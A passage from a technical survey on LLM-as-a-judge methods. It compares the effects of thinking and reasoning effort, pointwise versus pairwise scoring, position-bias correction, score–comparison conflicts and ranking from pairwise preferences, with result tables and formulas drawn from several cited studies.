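Thinking added about 10 points on average at every model size, but which comparisons improved most depended on the size. On the easy chat pairs, the smallest model gained 19 points and the largest gained one. On the hard chat pairs, the smallest gained two and the largest gained 19. Thinking seems to help most with comparisons near the limit of a judge's ability, because the smallest model couldn't handle the hard pairs even with thinking and the largest could already handle the easy ones without it.

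Safety is the exception. For the two larger models, a rubric raised safety accuracy by 11 to 13 points, while thinking added less than four. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out that policy by reasoning if it hasn't seen it. The main comparison doesn't include thinking combined with a rubric, so it doesn't show how much thinking would add once the judge has good criteria.

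Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The gains from thinking were again largest in maths and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, where thinking sometimes made the judge worse. In the failures the researchers examined, the judge had broadened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. The potential gain was also smaller for larger models because they already judged well without thinking.

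When both modes give the same verdict, the cheaper one is enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore train a router, RACER, that decides for each pair whether the judge should think. Let $r$ be 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, $c$ the number of tokens it takes, and $C$ the budget. The router $\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\rho}[r]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\rho}[c]\le C$$

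Here $\tilde\rho$ ranges over all mixes of questions that are close to the training data. The router must do well and stay within budget even on the worst of these mixes. In practice, training weights each example in proportion to $e^{(\bar r-r)/\tau}$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If $\tau$ is 1, a pair that the judge gets wrong counts 2.7 times as much as one it gets right. They report that this router trades off accuracy and cost better than ordinary routers when the questions change after training.

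Larger models benefit less in other settings too. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tests judges that handle both images and text, and finds that thinking mainly helps the smaller ones. At around 30 billion parameters, thinking did not significantly improve InternVL3.5. It helped Qwen3-VL judge reasoning problems but made it slightly worse on open-ended tasks.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both using thinking, against the best models that did not use it. The differences were mostly small, and they were statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, on two of five datasets. The models labeled data rather than judging other models' answers. The study also compared different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

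### How much thinking is enough?

For a current thinking model, the practical choice is usually how much reasoning effort to use. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten reasoning models check exam answers against a supplied correct answer at low and default effort. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at default. Lenient errors made up 66.9% of all errors at low effort and 69.2% at default, a difference that was not statistically significant.

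This is weak evidence about effort in general. Because the prompt included the correct answer, the judge mostly had to decide whether two answers matched. Most of the labels also came from the judges' own majority verdicts, which makes differences between settings harder to detect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not vary effort on the sentiment and toxicity ratings, for which they had human scores.

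A judge has more to check in a proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade proofs of olympiad problems with a reference solution in the prompt, then compared their pass or fail decisions with those of human experts. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs.

| Effort | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Spearman correlation | Cost |
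| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| High | 84.0% | 0.645 | 0.704 | $28.61 |

Quadrupling the cost produced no measurable improvement, although 200 proofs are too few to rule out a difference of a few points. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, however, Grayzel reports that effort made a large difference. At its highest setting, that model agreed with the experts on 85.1% of the proofs, averaged over four runs. A judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed on 71.5%.

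The same open model reached 97.9% at low effort and 98.0% at default in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. The two studies used different effort levels, but the contrast suggests that how much thinking helps depends on the task as well as the model. Finding the gap in a proof can take much more thought than matching a final answer to an answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default setting already includes thinking, and that may have been enough. SAGE also tested GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts became more consistent as effort rose from low to high, though the paper calls the improvement minor.

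### Which results concern agreement with people?

Many of the larger gains come from tests against benchmark labels, which often reflect correctness.

| Study | What changed | What the verdicts were compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chiang and Lee | explanation | human ratings |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | explanation | human scores |
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | explanation | unanimous human votes on MT-Bench, benchmark labels on RewardBench |
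| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | explanation, effort | the judge's other verdicts |
| Jayarao and colleagues | thinking on or off | benchmark labels |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | thinking on or off | benchmark labels |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | effort | labels based mostly on the judges' majority verdicts |
| Grayzel | effort | grades from human experts |

Reasoning before scoring can improve a judge's agreement with people. On MT-Bench, explaining first raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the human votes from 76.5% to 80.0% when it chose between two answers, and Mistral 7B's from 65.5% to 73.5%. But Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only pairs on which every voter agreed, which are the clearest cases. They left out 682 pairs, the ones where personal taste probably matters most.

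Reasoning may help less with matters of taste because there is no error to find. The results for open-ended tasks in *Multi-Crit* suggest this, as do the results for J1, a judge trained to reason. That training improved J1's accuracy on problems with correct answers much more than its agreement with chat users' votes. The evidence is limited because the tests that switch thinking on and off mostly use small models and benchmark labels, while the tests with human scores mostly use strong models.

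A developer with a strong judge and written criteria can start by asking for direct scores, averaging them and leaving reasoning effort at the default. Thinking is more likely to be worthwhile when a small judge is choosing between two answers, or when a judge of any size is checking a proof or a program. Because the effect varies so much between models, it makes sense to test the judge on a few hundred human-labelled items, with and without longer reasoning, before using longer reasoning on every item.

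## Should the judge score answers singly or compare two?

A strong judge usually agrees with people slightly more when it compares two answers, provided it judges them in both orders. Smaller judges more often do better when they score each answer alone. The choice also depends on the purpose, because a comparison can identify the better answer without showing whether either is good enough to use.

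### What each format asks

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time. Under one prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must give the answer a whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Under the paper's pairwise prompt, the judge sees two answers to the same question and must pick the better one, with a tie allowed only if they are "truly indistinguishable".

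For the question about the blood pressure drug, a pointwise judge might give the correct paraphrase a 4 and the wrong answer a 1. A pairwise judge would just pick the paraphrase. If both answers were wrong, it would probably still pick one.

A judge comparing two answers can measure each against the other, so it doesn't need a fixed standard for what earns a 4. But Wang, Zhang and Choi cite earlier findings that comparisons make both people and LLMs more likely to favour superficial traits such as length and tone. Pointwise judges, which score answers singly, are easier to fool with adversarial text.

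Forcing a judge to choose between two answers can also make a trivial difference look decisive. In Yagubyan's tests, neither judge's single scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers (p = 0.83 and 0.13). When they compared the answers, the judges still named winners, and they often reversed their choices on questions where the scores were almost equal.

### Position bias and how to cancel it

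A pairwise judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the source of the SAGE tests, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. The verdicts conflicted for 76% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some of these conflicts are random, since a judge can also change its verdict when the order stays the same.

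A simple model shows why judging both orders helps. Let $d$ be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and let $b$ be the pull of the first position. The log-odds that the judge picks A are then

$$d+b\ \text{ when A comes first}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d-b\ \text{ when A comes second}$$

The two verdicts conflict when $|b| > |d|$, so conflicts are most common when the answers are close in quality. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bias and leaves $d$. Averaging the two probabilities instead picks the same winner, because they add up to more than 1 exactly when $d$ is positive. All of this assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders.

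Suppose the judge compares the two answers about the drug and gives these probabilities:

| Order | Picks the correct answer | Picks the wrong answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer first | 0.90 | 0.10 | correct answer |
| Correct answer second | 0.40 | 0.60 | wrong answer |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | correct answer |

Many evaluations ask the judge for a verdict with the two answers in each order and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, even if the judge was much surer of one verdict than the other. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before deciding takes that difference into account. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two procedures with Llama 3.1 8B, which explained its verdicts and could declare ties. Averaging raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, judging without explanations, gained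 only one point on RewardBench (89.3% to 90.3%), presumably because its two verdicts rarely conflicted.

The averaged probability is also worth keeping as a measure of doubt. A win at 0.65 is much weaker evidence than a win at 0.95, and recording both simply as wins made the judges' predictions less well calibrated. Llama's RewardBench score also fell as the prompt offered more options, from 74.2% when it could only choose a winner to 73.2% when it could also declare a tie and 70.0% when it had to distinguish slight from clear preferences.

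### The comparison on code

Wang and colleagues also tested pairwise judging on their three coding tasks. Each task has 50 instructions with three answers each, which gives 150 pairs, or 300 comparisons when each pair is judged in both orders. They derived the correct verdicts from the human scores, counting a difference of less than half a point as a tie. They chose that threshold so that about a third of the pairs would tie and random guessing among "First", "Second" and "Draw" would be right a third of the time.

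BatchEval was most accurate on translation, at 65.33%, followed by G-Eval at 64.67%. G-Eval was most accurate on generation, at 54.67%. On summarization, no judge running on a large model did much better than guessing. Reported agreement after swapping the answers was only 21.33% for BatchEval and 17.33% for G-Eval on translation. Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging is inaccurate and inconsistent, and advise developers to score answers singly.

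The agreement figures can't mean what the paper takes them to mean. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, both verdicts can be right. If its verdicts conflict, at most one can be. With $a$ for the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, accuracy over both orders therefore cannot exceed

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1+a}{2}$$

The table applies this limit to the results on translation.

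| Judge | Reported agreement | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 10.67% | 55.33% | 51.00% |
| GPT-4o | 13.33% | 56.67% | 57.33% |
| G-Eval | 17.33% | 58.67% | 64.67% |
| BatchEval | 21.33% | 60.67% | 65.33% |

Three of the four judges exceed the limit. The accuracies seem to cover both orders, since 51.00% of 300 is a whole number (153) but 51.00% of 150 is not (76.5).

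A likely explanation is that the agreement figures count how often the judge's label stays the same after the two answers are swapped. If so, a low figure could be a sign of consistency, because a judge has to change its label from "First" to "Second" to keep picking the same answer. The paper defines agreement as making "the same judgment" after the swap, which could mean either the same label or the same answer.

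The results for Llama 2 fit the second reading better. It had the highest agreement on translation, at 78.67%, but its accuracy was only 36%, and its single scores had almost no correlation with the human ones. It seems more likely that Llama 2 kept naming the same position than that it was by far the most consistent judge. This is only an inference, because it may instead have produced unreadable output in both orders, which counted as a draw each time.

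Even if it is right, the judges were not fully consistent. Wang and colleagues set G-Eval's threshold so that about a third of its verdicts would be draws. If that held on translation, about 100 of the 300 comparisons were draws. Only 26 pairs kept the same label in both orders, and they account for at most 52 of those draws. The remaining draws, at least 48, must come from pairs that G-Eval called a draw in only one order, so about a third of all pairs or more changed label this way.

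The accuracies are also less disappointing than they look, because an accuracy of 57% isn't comparable to a correlation of 0.79. Below are estimates of how accurate each judge would have been if its single scores had decided the same three-way comparisons. They assume that score differences follow a normal distribution, that people and judges each declare a tie a third of the time, and that the correlations hold among answers to the same instruction.

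| Judge | Translation, estimate from single scores | Translation, measured pairwise | Generation, estimate from single scores | Generation, measured pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 58% | 51% | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 52% | 49% |
| G-Eval | 63% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| BatchEval | 66% | 65% | 55% | 53% |

By this estimate, the two plain judges did 3 to 10 points worse when comparing answers than when scoring them singly, while G-Eval and BatchEval did about the same either way. With 150 pairs per task, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. This is some evidence for single scores with a plain prompt, but much weaker than the agreement figures suggested. A direct test would convert the judges' actual single scores into verdicts on the same pairs.

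### A direct test of the two formats

Wang, Zhang and Choi ran that kind of test on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with the same judges, answers and measure of accuracy for each format. They also tried pair scoring, where the judge sees both answers and scores each. For both pairwise formats, they combined the results from showing the answers in each order. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the mean of the judge's probabilities and the better result from having the judge explain first or answer directly.

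| Judge | RewardBench, single scores | RewardBench, pair scoring | RewardBench, choosing | MT-Bench, single scores | MT-Bench, pair scoring | MT-Bench, choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 75.2 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 75.4 |

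GPT-4o did better on both benchmarks when choosing between two answers than when scoring them singly. All three small judges did better with single scoring, though on MT-Bench the difference was small for Llama and Mistral. Pair scoring was a good compromise on MT-Bench, where it matched or beat single scoring for every judge except Prometheus 2, for which it was less than a point worse.

GPT-4o's gain on RewardBench came mostly from maths and coding pairs, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.6%, and easy chat pairs (94.3% to 98.3%). On the hard chat pairs, which include many of LLMBar's misleading answers, choosing was no better than single scoring (79.4% against 79.8%), and pair scoring was much worse, at 70.8%. This fits the earlier finding that surface features influence a judge more when it sees two answers together.

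These judges date from 2024, and today's small models are stronger, so the model size at which comparing two answers becomes the better choice has probably fallen. Because the MT-Bench pairs leave out split votes, the results don't show which format is better when raters disagree.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

A judge can score one answer higher but prefer the other when comparing them directly. In SAGE, each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat had the highest match rate of the 13 judges, at 77.7% on the easy pairs but only 41.5% on the hard ones. The rates were 68.5% and 32.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53.1% and 20.2% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

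If there were no ties, a judge that chose at random in one format would match its choices in the other on about half the pairs. Every judge scored below that on the hard pairs, so equal scores probably counted as mismatches. In that case, many of the conflicts are pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score but picked a winner when comparing them. The researchers attribute the conflicts to the judges' poorly calibrated internal scales for scoring answers singly. But SAGE uses no human labels, so its data can't show which format was right.

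*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as a case where the lower-scored answer wins or ties the pairwise comparison, or where two answers with equal scores don't tie. So when a coarse scale gives two answers the same score, any preference between them in the comparison counts as a conflict.

Their remedy is to have the judge score on a 100-point scale, take the mean of its score distribution, and convert that mean back to the original scale. The table gives the share of conflicts among 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

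| Judge | Whole scores from 1 to 5 | G-Eval's weighted score | TrustJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from weighting the scores by their probabilities, which G-Eval already did. TrustJudge adds between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Even with this method, GPT-4o's scores and comparisons conflict on more than a fifth of the pairs, so ties explain only some of the conflicts. A developer who has both scores and comparisons can treat a conflict as a sign that the two answers are close, and have a person check the pair if the choice matters.

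### Circular preferences and rankings

Comparisons can also contradict one another, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. SAGE measures this by counting the fewest of a judge's 30 verdicts per question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 1.09 changes on the easy sets and 4.08 on the hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.41 and 8.87.

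Very little of this inconsistency is circular. Most of it comes from judges giving conflicting verdicts when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. Each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change on its own. Gemini's verdicts conflicted on 25% of the 15 hard pairs per question, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. For Llama, order conflicts account for about 8.6 of 8.87 changes.

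Human comparisons were not much more consistent. When different people judged the two orders on a sample of 50 questions, their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Those rates are higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but they measure disagreement between two people rather than one judge contradicting itself.

SAGE tested several remedies. Giving each question a fixed rubric cut the number of necessary changes by 11% and also reduced order conflicts. On the hard sets, a panel of three strong models needed 4% fewer changes than its best member. Debate with ChatEval was riskier, raising order conflicts on the hard pairs from 39% to 65% for Qwen3-4B but lowering them from 65% to 52% for Qwen3-30B.

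Wang, Song and colleagues found that most contradictions involve ties, such as when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. Their baseline recorded every order conflict as a tie, which made such cases more common. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from both orders. With $p_1(k)$ for the probability of outcome $k$ in the first order and $p_2$ for the probabilities in the second, it computes

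$$m(k)=p_1(k)+p_2(-k)\qquad k\in\{1,0,-1\}$$

Here 1 means that the first answer wins, −1 that the second wins, and 0 a tie. The sign changes in the second term because the answers are swapped. The outcome with the highest total becomes the verdict. The share of four-answer sets with a contradiction fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o and from 32.4% to 8.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama.

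Ties can seem to contradict each other without any error, because small differences can add up. Suppose three answers deserve 3.0, 3.25 and 3.5, and any gap below half a point counts as a tie. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. The rule that Wang and colleagues used to turn human scores for code into verdicts has this property.

Ranking many answers by comparison is also expensive. Scoring 100 answers singly takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. A sorting algorithm needs only about 660 comparisons, but it relies on consistent preferences, because it infers that A beats C from the other two results. PairS, a method that Liu, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to build rankings from an LLM's pairwise preferences. As Wang, Zhang and Choi describe it, one way to do this is to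 choose the most likely order overall:

$$\hat O=\arg\max_O\sum_{i\text{ above }j\text{ in }O}\log p(i\text{ beats }j)$$

Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.8, and C to A with 0.55. These preferences form a cycle, but the order A, B, C has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.32, and no other order exceeds 0.10. The method therefore ranks the answers A, B, C, which reverses only the judge's weakest preference, C over A.

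A strong judge can also rank a whole list in one call. GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench answers at a time with 86.8% accuracy, close to its best result from comparing pairs. Position bias is harder to remove from a list, though, because six answers have 720 possible orders.

### Which format suits which purpose

Single scores suit cases where an answer has to meet a standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric grading and student feedback among these uses, since partial credit depends on the individual solution and not on how it compares with another. Single scores also suit applying a pass mark or tracking a system's quality over several months, because a new version can win most of its comparisons with the old one and still fail too often to release.

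Comparing two answers works well for choosing between two models, prompts or drafts, especially when the judge is strong and the answers are close in quality. The developer should run each comparison in both orders and average the probabilities or several sampled verdicts. With a small judge, scoring answers singly and averaging over the score distribution is the safer default, but pair scoring is worth testing against it on human-labelled pairs.

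To find the best of many answers, a developer can score each one singly and then compare the top scorers in pairs. With 100 answers and five top scorers, this takes 100 calls for the scores and 20 for the comparisons.
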